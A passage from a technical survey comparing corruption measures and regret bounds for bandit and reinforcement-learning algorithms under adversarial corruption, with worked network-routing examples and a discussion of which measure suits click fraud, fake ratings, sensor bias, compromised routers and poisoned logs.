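Other learners do estimate the probabilities. In Ye, He and colleagues (2024), *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, the learner knows the rewards and fits a model of the transitions by maximum likelihood, which means that it favors the model under which the observed next states were most probable. The paper measures corruption by the likelihood-ratio deviation

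R = max_{s′} |p_t(s′|s, a)/p(s′|s, a) − 1|,

where the maximum covers the next states that are possible under the true law. If no other next states are possible under the corrupted law, then

TV(p_t, p) = ½ Σ p(s′)·|p_t(s′)/p(s′) − 1| ≤ ½R,

because the probabilities p(s′) sum to 1. For the change from 0.5 to 0.6, TV is 0.1 and R is 0.2, so the two sides are equal.

The converse does not hold in general, because R can be large even when TV is small. Suppose an adversary raises the probability of a next state from 0.001 to 0.101. It has to redirect only one packet in ten, so TV is still 0.1, but the state is now 101 times as likely as before, so R is 100. The table compares changes of the same size in a distribution over two possible next states.

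| Probability of one next state | ℓ1 distance | TV | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 → 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 → 0.101 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 0.101 → 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The last two rows show that R is not symmetric. Lowering a probability changes it by at most 100 percent, but raising a small one can multiply it many times. If every possible next state has a true probability of at least p_min, then R is at most TV/p_min, because no single probability can change by more than TV. In the third row this limit is 0.1/0.001 = 100, which equals R.

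Ratios matter to a maximum-likelihood learner because a rare event is strong evidence. Suppose the learner compares the true law with a wrong model that gives the rare state a probability of 0.101. On average, an uncorrupted observation shifts the log-likelihood by 0.10 toward the true law, and an observation from the corrupted law shifts it by 0.37 toward the wrong model. The learner therefore needs about 3.7 uncorrupted observations to offset each corrupted one. If the true probability is 0.5 and both the wrong model and the adversary raise it to 0.6, one uncorrupted observation is enough. TV is 0.1 in both cases and so doesn't reflect this difference, while R exaggerates it, since R is 100 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

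Ye and colleagues use the ratio because it gives |p_t(s′) − p(s′)| ≤ R·p(s′) for every next state. This lets them bound the effect of corruption on the log-likelihood by a product of the corruption and the learner's uncertainty, as in weighted regression for bandits. Using the ratio instead of TV makes little difference in the MDP behind their lower bound, where the best action leads to the goal with probability ¾ and the other actions with probability ¼. Making the best action look like the others gives TV = ½ and R = 2, so R is 4 times TV instead of 1,000 times.

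### States that were impossible before

The ratio p_t/p is undefined where p is zero, so the 2024 model requires the true and corrupted laws to have the same support, meaning that the same next states are possible under both. An adversary may make a rare state common, but it may not send the learner to a state that is impossible under the true law.

The conversion between R and TV depends on this restriction. Suppose a router always forwards packets to X, and an adversary diverts 10 percent of them to a dead end they could not reach before. The ratio at X is 0.9, so R over the originally possible states is 0.1. TV is also 0.1, which is more than ½R. Even if the adversary diverted every packet, R would be only 1.

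If every transition is deterministic, the restriction prevents the adversary from changing any of them, because no other distribution has the same support. C^P and the Bellman deviation have no such restriction. Under both, the diversion to the dead end has an ℓ1 distance of 0.2 and a total variation distance of 0.1, the same as a diversion to a state that was already possible. Maity and Mitra also let the adversary substitute any state.

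Taken literally, the requirement of equal support also forbids the adversary from reducing the probability of a possible next state to zero. The formula could handle this case, since the ratio would be 0 and the deviation would be 1.

### All states or only the learner's path

C^P and b_t use the largest deviation over all states and actions. The likelihood-ratio measure uses the deviation at the state the learner visits and the action it takes there. In their 2023 paper on function classes, Ye and colleagues also measure the Bellman deviation at the visited state and chosen action. The two kinds of measure differ in the same way as C∞ and C in bandits.

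As in bandits, an adversary who sees the learner's move first can make the two equal. Chen and colleagues allow this with a "cheated" adversary, who may see the learner's state and action at every step before choosing the corruption. In Lykouris and colleagues' paper, the adversary sees only the learner's randomized policy and must choose the corruption before the episode.

The path can depend on the corruption. Suppose 1 percent of packets normally pass through a remote router. If an adversary raises this to 11 percent and also corrupts the transitions there, the corrupted transitions affect eleven times as many packets as they would alone. Counting deviations along the corrupted path accounts for this. By the step-by-step replacement described above, the value of the learner's policy changes by at most the expected sum of |r_t − r| + TV along the path in the corrupted MDP. Ye and colleagues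 accordingly take expectations under the corrupted transitions in their regret proof. But this sum does not bound how much the values of other policies change, because those policies may visit other states.

The next table compares three attacks on a network with ten hops over 10,000 episodes. Each corrupted router has two possible next states, and rewards stay the same. The slight shift raises the probability of one next state from 0.5 to 0.51 at all routers in every episode. The rare-state attack raises it from 0.001 to 0.101 at the first hop in 1,000 episodes. The remote attack raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 in every episode, but only at one router, which the learner reaches in 100 episodes.

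| Measure | Slight shift | Rare state | Remote router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted episodes, Lykouris and colleagues | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| C^P, Chen and colleagues | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Σ_t b_t, Wei and colleagues | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Bellman deviation on the path, Ye and colleagues (2023) | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Likelihood-ratio deviation on the path, Ye and colleagues (2024) | 200 | 100,000 | 20 |

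In the last three rows, rewards are scaled so that the total reward in an episode is at most 1, so the regret over 10,000 episodes cannot exceed 10,000. A bound that contains the likelihood-ratio total is therefore uninformative for the rare-state attack, even though the attack affects only a tenth of the episodes and a tenth of the packets in each. For the remote router, the likelihood-ratio total is 20, but Σ_t b_t is 10,000, so a bound that contains Σ_t b_t is uninformative.

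### Factors of the episode length

The two measures by Ye and colleagues are small partly because their budgets apply to each step separately. The slight shift adds 100 to the Bellman deviation at each of the ten hops, but the budget only has to cover the 100 at one hop. In both papers, a budget of C therefore allows a total of up to HC over all steps. This factor of H is explicit in the 2024 regret bound, where the corruption term is H·C times the eluder dimension. In the 2023 bound, the term is C times a "dimension" that sums over H function classes, which includes the factor implicitly.

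The scale of the rewards can hide another factor of H. Suppose each hop pays up to 1, so that an episode pays up to H. Multiplying all rewards by 1/H also multiplies C^r and the regret by 1/H, but leaves C^P unchanged, because probabilities do not depend on the unit of reward. Before scaling, the change in a policy's value in episode t is at most

(H/2)·c_t^P + c_t^r,

because future rewards can total H and TV is half the ℓ1 distance. Chen and colleagues use the slightly looser limit H·c_t^P + c_t^r. After scaling, the corresponding limit is ½c_t^P + c_t^r, with c_t^r now in the smaller unit. A unit of C^P can therefore cost up to H/2 in one paper's unit of reward and only ½ in another's. For the same reason, *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (2025) divides earlier regret bounds by the episode length before comparing them with its own, which assume a total loss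 of order 1 per episode.

Wei and colleagues limit the reward at each step to 1/H and then multiply the deviation by H. In terms of rewards between 0 and 1 per step, their measure is

b_t = max_{s,a} (|r_t − r| + H·TV(p_t, p)),

so a transition change already counts H times as much as a reward change of the same size. Simply adding C^r and C^P does not do this, and a bound of the form √T + C^r + C^P has to hide the extra factor of H elsewhere.

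Limiting the total reward is also less restrictive than limiting the reward at each step. If a packet earns its whole reward on arrival, the reward at that step can be as large as 1 in the papers by Ye and colleagues, but only 1/H in the paper by Wei and colleagues. Chen and colleagues require only that an episode's total lie between 0 and H, so a single step can give a reward of H. The formula for c_t^r adds the largest change at every step. If different routes give their full reward at different steps, an adversary who erases all these rewards can therefore make c_t^r as large as H², even though no policy's value can change by more than H.

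The table lists the scales and the largest corruption that a single episode can contribute.

| Paper | Reward or loss | How steps combine | Most per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | 0 to 1 per step | One count for the episode | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Total of 0 to H | Sum over steps | 2H for transitions |
| Jin and colleagues | 0 to 1 per step | Sum over steps | 2H for transitions |
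| Li and colleagues | 0 to 1 per step | Sum over steps | H, losses only |
| Wei and colleagues | 0 to 1/H per step | H times the largest deviation | H + 1 |
| Ye and colleagues (2023) | Total of at most 1 | Separate budget for each step | 2 at each step |
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | Total of at most 1 | Separate budget for each step | No general limit |

With H = 10, an adversary who replaces the entire MDP in 50 episodes causes a corruption of 50 under the first measure, up to 1,000 under C^P and up to 550 under the measure of Wei and colleagues. If two papers state a corruption term of order C, their bounds for this attack can differ by a factor of 20 solely because they measure C differently.

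## Regret when transitions are corrupted

A corrupted transition changes the later steps of an episode. It also distorts the learner's estimate of the transition law, which is based on the next states the learner observes. A regret bound has to cover both effects.

### How one diversion affects the later steps

Consider a fixed policy. Let q_h(s) be the probability that it is in state s at step h under the true transition law p, and let q̃_h(s) be the same probability under the corrupted law p̃. One step later, the two probabilities differ by

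Σ_{s′} (q̃_h(s′) − q_h(s′))·p̃(s|s′) + Σ_{s′} q_h(s′)·(p̃(s|s′) − p(s|s′)),

where p(s|s′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s when the policy chooses the action. The first sum carries over the difference that already existed at step h. It cannot grow, because the probabilities of all moves out of s′ add up to 1. The second sum is the new difference, and its total over all s is at most the largest ℓ1 change at step h. Chen and colleagues repeat this argument at every step to prove that the total difference is at most the sum of the largest earlier changes. Their lemma also caps the difference at 1, but the correct cap is 2.

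A second lemma bounds the change in a policy's value by H·c_t^P + c_t^r. This bound can be far too large because it ignores when the corruption happens. With H = 10, diverting 10 percent of the packets at the first hop can lower the value by up to 0.9, but diverting them at the ninth can lower it by at most 0.1, because only the last reward remains. The bound is 2 in both cases, since c_t^P is 0.2. A tighter bound multiplies the total variation distance at step h by H − h, the number of steps that remain.

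The lemma also limits the damage to the learner's estimates. Chen and colleagues store the transitions they observe and recombine them into F simulated episodes for each policy. Some of the stored transitions are corrupted, so these episodes come from a mixture of true and corrupted laws. The estimated value of a policy is then off by at most

(H·C^P + C^r)/F,

plus the usual sampling error. With H = 10, C^P = 1,000, F = 100,000 and no reward corruption, this is 0.1. It corresponds to the error of C/n after n plays of an arm in a bandit problem.

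### Why the adversary needs a budget

Schlisselberg and colleagues use a problem that works like a combination lock to show why unrestricted transition changes force regret exponential in H. The problem has two states, and a hidden coin toss at every step of every episode decides which one is good. The learner starts in the good state and stays in whichever state is good as long as it plays the secret action for each step. After one wrong action, it is in the bad state for the rest of the episode.

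The learner sees which state it is in, but not whether that state is good, so it can't find the secret actions one at a time. The only useful signal is a random loss of 0 or 1 at the end, which is slightly less likely to be 1 if every action was correct. With A actions per step, the learner faces a bandit problem with A^H arms, one for each sequence of actions, and its regret is at least of order √(A^H·T) when T is large enough. For S states, the paper uses several such locks one after another to prove a lower bound of order √(A^H·S·T), and it gives an algorithm that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. Tian and colleagues had already proved a lower bound of √(2^H·T) for two states and two actions in 2021.

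With five actions and ten steps, there are about 9.8 million action sequences, so a million episodes are too few to try each one once. C^P is also close to HT, because the fixed law closest to the changing ones sends the learner to each state with probability ½ and is at ℓ1 distance 1 from the actual law at every transition. A bound of √T + C^P therefore correctly gives no useful guarantee.

The difficulty comes from seeing only one path per episode. If the learner could see the whole transition law after each episode, an algorithm by Schlisselberg and colleagues would have regret of order √(H³S²AT·log A), even if it still saw only the losses along its path. For S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this expression is about 900,000, while the maximum possible regret is 10 million. However, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed in 2013 that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard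 even with full information.

### Tabular problems

With a limit on total corruption, the best regret rate for tabular MDPs is √T + C, ignoring factors of S, A and H. It took several papers to reach this rate without knowing C. Wei and colleagues summarize the 2019 bound of Lykouris and colleagues as (1 + C)√T + C² and that of Chen and colleagues as √T + C². With T = 1,000,000 and C = 500, these bounds are 751,000 and 251,000, compared with 1,500 for √T + C.

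Chen and colleagues treat each policy as an arm. With S = 10 states, A = 5 actions and horizon H = 10, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, so the learner cannot try each one and has to estimate them all from shared data. If the estimation takes longer than it would with little corruption, the learner discards the data and starts again. An adversary can exploit this by first corrupting the data without triggering a restart, which leaves the learner with wrong estimates of which policies are good. It can then force repeated restarts while the learner keeps relying on those estimates. This produces the terms (C^P)²/H and C^P·C^r/H² in the regret bound.

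The bound also contains the terms S²A²H²·C^P and SA·C^r. In the example, a unit of transition corruption adds 250,000 to the bound through the first term, while a unit of reward corruption adds only 50 through the second. The part without corruption is also large, and falls below the maximum regret of HT only after about 1.25 billion episodes, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The result's main contribution was to separate C from √T.

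When the adversary sees each action before tampering, Chen and colleagues use elimination with an allowance of order √T for corruption. The regret bound contains the squares of both C^r and C^P. They conjecture that a squared term is unavoidable here, as it is for linear bandits when the learner does not know C and must keep regret near √T when there is no corruption.

Wei and colleagues reach √T + C with their model selection method. Each copy of the underlying algorithm estimates the transition law, adds a bonus for uncertainty and plays the policy that looks best. With a sufficient guess θ, its regret is of order

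√(SAT) + S²A + SAθ,

up to powers of H and logarithms. The last term comes from the bonus. After n visits to a state-action pair, a total corruption of θ can shift its estimates by about θ/n, and these errors add up to about θ·log T over all visits. The adversary cannot spend its whole budget at every pair the learner visits, but the learner doesn't know where it will strike and has to make the full allowance at all SA pairs. With S = 10, A = 5, T = 1,000,000 and θ = 1,000, the three terms are about 7,100, 500 and 50,000. The total reward per episode is at most 1 here, so the maximum regret is 1,000,000.

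*On Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Corruption and Its Application to Block MDP* proved a matching lower bound in 2021. A version of the coin-toss example shows why corruption must add to the regret. Suppose one of two links at the first hop leads to a fast route, which pays 1 at each of the remaining nine steps, and the other leads to a dead end. In every episode the adversary tosses a coin and swaps the two destinations if it lands heads. The learner cannot tell which link is truly better, so it picks the wrong one half the time and loses 4.5 per episode on average. Each swap adds 2 to C^P, so the corruption averages 1 per episode. Each unit of C^P therefore adds 4.5 to the regret, measured on the true MDP.

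### When the losses change as well

Wei and colleagues assume a true MDP with fixed rewards. If an opponent changes only the losses, but in every episode, C is of order T and their bound is linear in T, although sublinear regret is possible. Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound of √T + C^P on the actual losses and transitions, however much the losses change. Converting this to regret on a true MDP adds at most on the order of C^P plus the total corruption of the losses, so their result implies the √T + C bound.

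Their learner keeps a set of plausible transition laws. If it has visited a state-action pair m times and moved to s′ in a fraction p̄ of these visits, it considers probabilities for s′ within

16√(p̄·ι/m) + 64(C^P + ι)/m

of p̄ plausible, where ι is a logarithm. The first term covers noise, and the second includes the most that corruption can have shifted the observed frequency. Suppose p̄ is 0.5 and C^P is 100. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the allowance for noise is 0.007 after 10,000 visits and the allowance for corruption is 0.01. Both are 0.005 after 20,000 visits, and from then on noise is the larger problem.

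A larger set ensures that the underlying law stays in it, but corruption can still bias the estimated losses. The learner divides each observed loss by u, the highest probability of reaching the state under any law in the set. Suppose u is 0.01 for some state, and an adversary diverts an additional 10 percent of packets there in one episode. The probability of reaching the state rises from 0.01 to 0.11, but the learner still divides by 0.01, so its loss estimate is on average eleven times too high. If the best policy goes through this state, the learner greatly overestimates that policy's loss.

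To compensate, the learner subtracts a bonus from the estimated loss. If it knew the corruption c_t^P in each episode, it could use a bonus of about c_t^P/u. It knows only the total, C^P, so Jin and colleagues apply the bonus in advance. They group the values of u into ranges that differ by a factor of 2. The bonus for a state is 4H/u in the first C^P/(2H) episodes in which u falls into a given range, and zero in later episodes in that range. With H = 10 and C^P = 1,000, this means a bonus of 40/u in 50 episodes. One episode can contain at most 2H of corruption, so the total bonus is large enough even if the corruption occurs in other episodes.

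The bonus is largest where u is small, but the learner rarely visits those states. Since the learner reaches a state with probability at most about u, the expected bonus per state and episode is at most about 4H. Over C^P/(2H) episodes, this adds up to 2C^P for each state and range, or S·C^P over all states, up to a logarithmic factor. The method requires knowing C^P, but a general reduction in the same paper removes this requirement.

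When the transitions are fixed but unknown, corrupted losses can add much less regret. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* gives a bound of U + √(UC), where C is the corruption of the losses and U is the regret bound without corruption, which grows only like log² T if the best policy is clearly better than the others. With U = 1,000 and C = 10,000, the bound is about 4,200. This regret is measured on the corrupted losses, and measuring it on the true losses could add an amount of order C. Jin and colleagues prove a similar bound for corrupted transitions, with an additional C^P term.

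### Linear MDPs and larger model classes

Wei and colleagues give two algorithms for linear MDPs, neither of which requires knowing the corruption in advance. The efficient one is based on LSVI-UCB, the counterpart of LinUCB for linear MDPs. Its regret is √(d³T) + d·C_sq, up to powers of H and logarithms, where C_sq now stands for √(T Σ_t b_t²) and b_t is their Bellman deviation for episode t. The other algorithm uses a tighter measure of corruption, Σ_t b_t, but is too slow to run. Its regret is √T + Σ_t b_t, up to factors that grow at most logarithmically with T.

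In 2023, Ye and colleagues gave a practical method whose regret has an additive corruption term, for a learner who knows the corruption budget. The learner works backward from the last step. At each step, it uses regression on the current state and action to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. A corrupted transition changes the average of this target by at most the Bellman deviation, so it affects the regression in the same way as a corrupted reward. The learner can therefore protect itself as in a contextual bandit, by giving less weight to observations with high uncertainty.

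The difference from a bandit is that the target also depends on the data, because the next value contains a bonus that the learner computed from past observations. The regression has to work for every bonus that could arise, and there may be too many of them for a useful bound. For general function classes, Ye and colleagues limit this number by computing the bonus from a selected subset of the data. The regret is of order

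√(TH·dim·log N) + ζ·dim,

where ζ is the corruption budget for each step, dim is the sum of the eluder dimensions over all H steps, and N measures the size of the function class. In a linear MDP, dim is about Hd, so the corruption term is Hdζ. The method is efficient if the learner can solve the weighted regressions efficiently.

In 2024, Ye and colleagues applied the same idea to maximum-likelihood estimates of the transition law. The learner divides the log-likelihood of each observed transition by max(1, U/α), where U is the uncertainty and α is inversely proportional to the corruption budget C. It keeps all models whose weighted log-likelihood is close to the best and follows the one that promises the most reward. For linear MDPs the regret is of order

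H·log B·√(dT·log M) + HdC,

where M is the number of candidate models and B is the largest ratio between a candidate's transition probability and the true one. The learner has to search through all M models, which is practical only for small classes. If it doesn't know C, it has to guess a budget, as in a bandit problem.

The paper also proves that any algorithm can be forced to have expected regret of at least

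(H − 2)(d − 1)C/64,

even if it knows C, provided that T is at least of order dCH + H². Since C is a separate budget for each step, this is of order d per unit of total corruption, as in a linear bandit.

In the hard example, the likelihood-ratio deviation is four times the total variation distance, so the lower bound has the same form in terms of total variation. The corruption terms of both papers are therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors, each in its own measure. If the adversary changes only transition probabilities and adds no new next states, the 2023 term is smaller. The advantage of the model-based method is that it does not need a function class that contains the result of every backward step.

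The table compares two attacks in a linear MDP with d = 10, H = 10 and T = 1,000,000, where the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Each state-action pair leads to one of two next states, each with probability 0.5. In the burst attack, the adversary shifts these probabilities by 0.1 at every step of 1,000 episodes. In the steady attack, it shifts them by 0.0001 at every step of every episode. The numbers in the table omit constants and logarithms, and those for Wei and colleagues omit further factors of H.

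| Method | Corruption term | Burst | Steady attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, efficient | d·C_sq | 316,000 | 10,000 |
| Ye and colleagues (2023) | Hdζ | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ye and colleagues (2024) | HdC | 20,000 | 20,000 |

### One vulnerable step in every episode

All these bounds add up corruption over episodes, so they can fail if an adversary controls just one step in every episode. Suppose there are 10 states, an episode has 10 steps, and the learner plays 1,000,000 episodes. At the third hop of each episode, the adversary picks a router at random and sends all packets there. The best fixed law gives each router a probability of 0.1, which is an ℓ1 distance of 1.8 from the actual transition in each episode. C^P is therefore 1.8 million and grows in proportion to T. The analysis of Jin and colleagues multiplies C^P by S, the number of states, which makes the corruption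 term 18 million, although the learner can lose at most 10 million. If the adversary picked the same router in every episode, C^P would be zero under their definition.

Schlisselberg and colleagues assume that an adversary controls the transitions at Λ fixed steps and that the transition probabilities at all other steps never change. The losses may change at every step. They show that regret of order √T is possible, and that it grows exponentially only with Λ, not with the horizon H.

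Their method separates what the adversary controls from what it doesn't. Suppose a policy reaches router R at the third hop with probability 0.4 and always uses link 1 there. If the packet then goes to router X, the policy later reaches router Z with probability 0.5. The product of these two probabilities, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, is the same in every episode. If the adversary sends packets from R to X with probability 0.3 in one episode and 0.9 in the next, the probability of reaching Z by this path is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 in the first episode and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 in the second.

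In general, a condition c specifies the state, the action and the next state at each adversarial step so far. The probability of being in state s and taking action a in episode t is

q_t(s, a) = Σ_c μ(s, a, c)·ρ_t(c),

where μ depends only on the policy and the fixed transitions, and ρ_t(c) is the probability that the adversary's transitions lead to the next states in c. The learner can treat ρ_t(c) times the loss as a loss that an opponent chooses freely. Algorithms for adversarial losses already handle this with regret of order √T.

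The learner does not need to estimate the adversary's transition law. If it observes a loss after condition c, it divides the loss by an upper estimate of μ(s, a, c), and it records zero for all other conditions. Since it meets the condition with probability μ·ρ_t, the average of these values is close to ρ_t times the loss. The drawback is the number of conditions, which is 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 for one adversarial step and grows exponentially with Λ.

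The learner's policy may also depend on c, so later actions can take into account what happened at the adversarial step. For example, suppose routers X and Y both lead to Z, and the adversary sends packets to X when link 1 out of Z will be fast and to Y when link 2 will be fast. A policy that depends on the route can always pick the fast link, but a Markov policy cannot because it depends only on the current state and step.

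Against the best policy with memory, the regret is at most of order

H·S^Λ·√(T·S·A^(Λ+1)) + √(H⁴S²AT) + H³S²A,

up to logarithms. For one adversarial step in the example, the three terms are 1.6 million, 2.2 million and 0.5 million, for a total of 4.3 million out of a possible 10 million. The second term is the cost of learning the ordinary transitions and would remain without any adversarial step. After 100 million episodes, the bound allows an average loss of 0.39 per episode, compared with 4.3 after one million. A bound with C^P never falls below 1.8 per episode, even if we ignore all its other factors.

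If the adversarial steps are consecutive, the first term improves to H√(T·S^(Λ+2)·A^(Λ+1)). This power of S comes from the theorem; the paper's abstract gives a lower one. When regret is measured against the best Markov policy, a second algorithm replaces S^(Λ+2) with S³. It chooses one plan for the whole adversarial block, assigning an action to every state at every step of the block. One episode then gives information about all plans that would have led to the same actions, so the number of plans does not appear in the regret bound. The number of plans does make the algorithm slow, however. With 10 states and 5 actions, there are 5¹⁰ plans, or about 9.8 million, even for a single step.

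The table shows the full bounds for the example, in millions and without constants and logarithms. A value above 10 is uninformative.

| Adversarial steps | Best policy with memory, any positions | Best policy with memory, consecutive | Best Markov policy, consecutive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 38 | 14 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 793 | 82 | 10.6 |

Regret depends on whether it is measured under the true or the altered transitions. In the coin-toss example, the adversary changes only the first step, yet every algorithm loses 4.5 per episode on the true MDP. Schlisselberg and colleagues, like Jin and colleagues, use the altered transitions, under which each link leads to the fast route in about half of the episodes. No fixed policy then does much better than the learner, so Jin and colleagues' C^P term is far larger than the best possible regret for this attack.

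Both algorithms need to know which steps are adversarial. If the learner knows only how many there are, it can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of steps and use Exp3 to choose among the copies. Each copy learns only from episodes in which it acts, so the learner also picks a copy at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of the episodes, which is 1 percent when T is one million. This adds a term of order T^(2/3) to the regret, which Schlisselberg and colleagues consider unlikely to be optimal.

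The example given is a vulnerable router in a network, but the model limits the number of adversarial steps, not the number of routers. If an adversary controls every router at the third hop, that counts as one adversarial step. If it controls a single router that packets can reach at any of the first nine hops, there are nine adversarial steps, and the bound is again exponential in nearly the whole episode length.

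## Which measure fits which attacker

Whether a corruption budget is realistic depends on what the source of the corruption can see, what it can change, and how much money or effort each change takes. The table describes seven sources. Two of them, a biased sensor and an outage, involve no attacker, but a learner needs protection from them too.

| Source | Can see | Can change | Pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
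| Click bot | The ad on its own page view | Its own response | Each search |
| Fake ratings | Public ratings | Adds records for any item | Each account |
| Biased sensor | Nothing | Every reading, by a small amount | Nothing |
| Short outage | Nothing | All readings for a limited time | Nothing |
| Falsified batch report | The action and its results | A reported average | Each report, or each fake click behind it |
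| Compromised router | Packets that reach it | Their next hop | One break-in |
| Tampered training log | All recorded actions and rewards | Any recorded reward | One break-in, or each edit |

### Click fraud and fake ratings

Suppose a platform shows ten ads equally often, and a fraudster wants to hurt one that has a true click rate of 0.05. A bot makes 10,000 searches. It never clicks on that ad and imitates an ordinary user when any other ad appears. The targeted ad appears in about 1,000 searches, and the bot lowers its mean reward by 0.05 each time, so C is about 50. C∞ is 500, because it includes the 0.05 reduction the bot plans for all 10,000 searches, whether or not the targeted ad appears.

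C fits this attacker because the bot sees the ad before it responds. At first, using C∞ instead makes little difference, since the corruption terms KC and C∞ are both 500. But if the platform shows the ad in only 1 percent of searches, C drops to 5 and KC to 50, while C∞ stays at 500.

Neither sum equals what the fraudster pays, which is the price of 10,000 searches. C also depends on the direction of the fraud, since a missing click on this ad adds 0.05 and a fake click adds 0.95. A budget of 50 therefore covers 1,000 missing clicks or about 53 fake ones. C reflects the effect on the ad's estimated click rate, while the number of page views reflects the expense.

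An attacker can submit fake ratings for an item without waiting for the platform to show it. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers, but someone can register fake accounts and rate any restaurant. They argue that the usual attack models let an attacker act too often and give it too few targets to choose from.

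C has no place for a rating of an item that the learner did not play. Zeng and colleagues therefore treat each fake record as an extra round. They count the fake records, N_F, and also add up how far each one is from the item's true average:

C_F = Σ |fake reward − μ(a)|.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C_F is at most N_F.

### Biased sensors and outages

The uniform measure C_ms fits best for a sensor with a guaranteed accuracy of ±0.01, because the guarantee applies to every reading. Over a million rounds, C_ms is 10,000, and so is C if every reading is off by the full 0.01. With d = 25, √d·C_ms is 50,000, while dC is 250,000. The larger term allows for an attacker who concentrates corruption on the most influential observations, which the sensor's accuracy guarantee rules out.

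Even √d·C_ms overstates the harm if the sensor adds the same 0.01 to every reading. In a linear bandit, the learner can add a feature that equals 1 for every action, and the offset becomes one more unknown parameter. This raises d from 25 to 26 and reduces the corruption to zero. The extra feature does not work if the error depends on the action, for example if the sensor is less sensitive at high values.

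An outage resembles the burst attack from the earlier comparison, so C∞ fits it much better than the squared or uniform measures. If an outage makes the system record a reward of 0 in 100 rounds, and true average rewards are at most 0.5, then C∞ is at most 50.

C∞ can still be too pessimistic here. If the learner plays all remaining arms equally often, the zeros lower their averages by about the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change. If the system marks the readings as missing, the learner can skip them, and there is no corruption. The learner then learns nothing for 100 rounds, which adds at most 50 to its regret.

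### Batch reports and training logs

In the setting of Kim and colleagues, a platform relies on others to report clicks. Suppose an ad has a true click rate of 0.05, and a report covering 1,000 views gives a rate of 0.15. The report adds 0.1 to C.

If someone simply entered a wrong number, the natural budget is the number of false reports. Each can change a click rate by at most 1, so C is at most that number. If bots produced the extra clicks, the fraudster needed about 100 of them, and C understates the effort by a factor of 1,000. A better budget for this fraudster multiplies each deviation by the number of views n_t in the report:

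Σ_t n_t·|c_t|.

This is the number of fake clicks, and it would also equal C if the learner treated every page view as a separate round.

An attacker who edits a training log already knows which actions the learner drew, so drawing them at random offers no protection. C therefore fits this attacker better than C∞, which also counts the edits the attacker would have made if the learner had drawn other actions.

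For attacks on logged data, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) instead measures the changes by their ℓ2 norm, √(Σ_t ε_t²), which equals C_sq/√T. In the paper's example, a news site collects clicks during the day and updates its algorithm at night, and an attacker alters the data before the update.

The choice of norm affects how much corruption an attack is assigned. To lower an average over 100 records by 0.1, an attacker can lower every record by 0.1 or ten records by 1. C is 10 either way. The ℓ2 norm is 1 for the small edits and 3.2 for the large ones, but the small edits change 100 records instead of 10. The ℓ2 norm suits an attacker who wants to avoid conspicuous changes, and the number of edits suits one who has to alter each record by hand. Neither measure limits an intruder who can rewrite the whole log unnoticed. In the news example, small edits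 are impossible because every reward is 0 or 1.

Liu and Shroff simulated attacks on three standard algorithms, using 1,000 batches of 1,000 rounds with normally distributed noise. The algorithms were UCB, which plays the arm with the highest optimistic estimate; ε-greedy, which usually plays the arm with the best average but sometimes a random one; and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average for each arm and plays the arm with the highest draw. All the attacks succeeded. The ℓ2 norm of the changes was less than 2 percent of the ℓ2 norm of the rewards for UCB, less than 10 percent for ε-greedy and less than 5 percent for Thompson sampling. If the average reward is about 0.8, then C was at most about 16 for UCB, compared with a total reward of 800.

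### A compromised router

An intruder who takes over a router only has to break in once and can then divert every packet that arrives. C^P keeps growing with the number of episodes, although the intruder's effort does not. Counting the vulnerable steps, as Schlisselberg and colleagues do, is more realistic when the attacker has permanent control.

C^P is a reasonable measure if the intruder avoids detection by acting rarely. If, in 100 of 10,000 episodes, the intruder diverts all packets at one hop, this adds at most 200 to C^P. C^P still overstates the damage if few packets pass through the hijacked router. The likelihood-ratio deviation does not fit this attack, because the intruder can send packets to places they could not reach before.

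### What published attacks cost

Attack studies measure how much corruption an attacker needs to make a learner choose a particular bad action almost every time. An attack usually counts as successful if the learner plays this action in all but a vanishing fraction of the rounds and the total corruption grows more slowly than T.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, add up the absolute changes to the rewards of played arms, as C does. They prove that a total change of order log T is enough to attack UCB and ε-greedy successfully. In a simulation with two arms, ε-greedy played the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without an attack. UCB played it in all but 2 of 10 million rounds under attack and in only 156 without one.

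These attacks need little corruption because the algorithms learn quickly. The attacker only has to alter the rewards of the other arms, and a learner whose regret grows like log T soon stops playing those. The corruption needed to ruin an algorithm is of the order of its regret on clean data, as in the impossibility proof for an unknown C. For T = 1,000,000, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000, so an algorithm with regret of order log T can take much less corruption to ruin than one with regret of order √T.

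Wang and colleagues use this rule to separate an attack budget, C, from a corruption budget, C∞. When the corruption budget is unknown, regret of order log² T + C∞ is possible if the number of arms and the gaps between them are fixed. When the attack budget is unknown, they show that no regret bound can take the form of a power of log T plus a power of C. When the budget is known, the two settings differ by the factor of K from the example with ten ads.

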